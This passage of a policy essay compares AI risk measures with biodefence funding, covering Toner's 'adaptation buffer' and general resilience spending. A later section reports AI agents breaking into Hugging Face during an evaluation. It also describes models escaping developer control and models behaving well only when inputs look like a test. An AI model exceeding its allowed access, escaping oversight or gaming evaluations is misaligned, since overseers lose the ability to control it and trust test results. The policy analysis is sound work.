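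She calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies would use it to build cyber defences with the best models, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. Developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of new capabilities for a limited time, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that this work starts sooner.

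Toner's account deals with timing better than BioShield's law does, since the law sets no deadline for responding to a threat. It also fits the biodefence approach quite well. Toner does not specify who would announce that a buffer had begun or where the money would come from, and a formal finding with a reserved fund could settle both.

The buffer may begin with a mistaken forecast. Toner thought the evidence was already a clear warning that models could help novices create known pathogens, but the trial of mid-2025 models found that they gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks. Acting on that forecast would have done little harm if the government had paid only for DNA screening.

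Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short. She is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Her essay describes the delay before equivalent open models appear as "months or years", but the 2026 measurements are all in months. Work that takes longer, such as replacing old hospital equipment, has to begin before any model has the capability.

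That is the strongest reason for general resilience funding, which would improve hospitals, water companies and public health laboratories without waiting for a finding. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of the idea. It argues that controlling which systems people develop becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. It concludes that societies should also reduce the harm a capability does after it has spread.

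General resilience works against threats that officials failed to predict, and it doesn't require them to win an argument about how dangerous AI is. Its weakness is political, because supporters of almost any public project can say it improves resilience, and no particular event makes the spending urgent. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour this approach, call the government's record on it underwhelming. The two kinds of funding would work better together, with a steady budget for basic defences and a reserved fund for extra work when a finding shows that something specific has changed.

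### AI systems that act outside their instructions

The comparison with biodefence is closest for misuse, because in both cases a hostile person uses something dangerous against the public. It is weakest for AI systems that act outside their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

A system that escapes its developer's control may give defenders less warning than a terrorist would. A terrorist has to wait until a model is available, so the lag before open-weight models catch up gives defenders a few months. An escaped system can do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Even the five-month version of the process would be too slow for that case, and the developer would need its safeguards in place before it started the test.

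Test evidence is also less reliable for AI than for pathogens. Anthrax spores behave the same way in a government laboratory as anywhere else, but an AI model may behave well when its inputs look like a test and differently when they do not, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will act in use. Officials could still determine whether a model can, for example, break out of a secure network, but would find it harder to establish whether it would do so without instructions.

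The developer also controls most of the useful safeguards, including limits on what its agents can access, human monitoring, and a way to stop them. Regulatory duties therefore suit these safeguards better than public money does. Research is an exception, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will follow its instructions. Public grants could support that research, but it is too early for a purchase commitment.

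Toner excludes this danger from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to new tools in the hands of criminals but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would be enough. She thinks controls on advanced chips are more realistic against this danger than against terrorists, because the concern is with the few developers that can afford the largest computing centres.

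Some purchases under a BioShield for AI could still help. Faster software repair and stronger cryptography make a network harder to enter, whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent acting without instructions. They offer much less protection inside the developer's own network, because the agent may already have passwords and permission to run code there.
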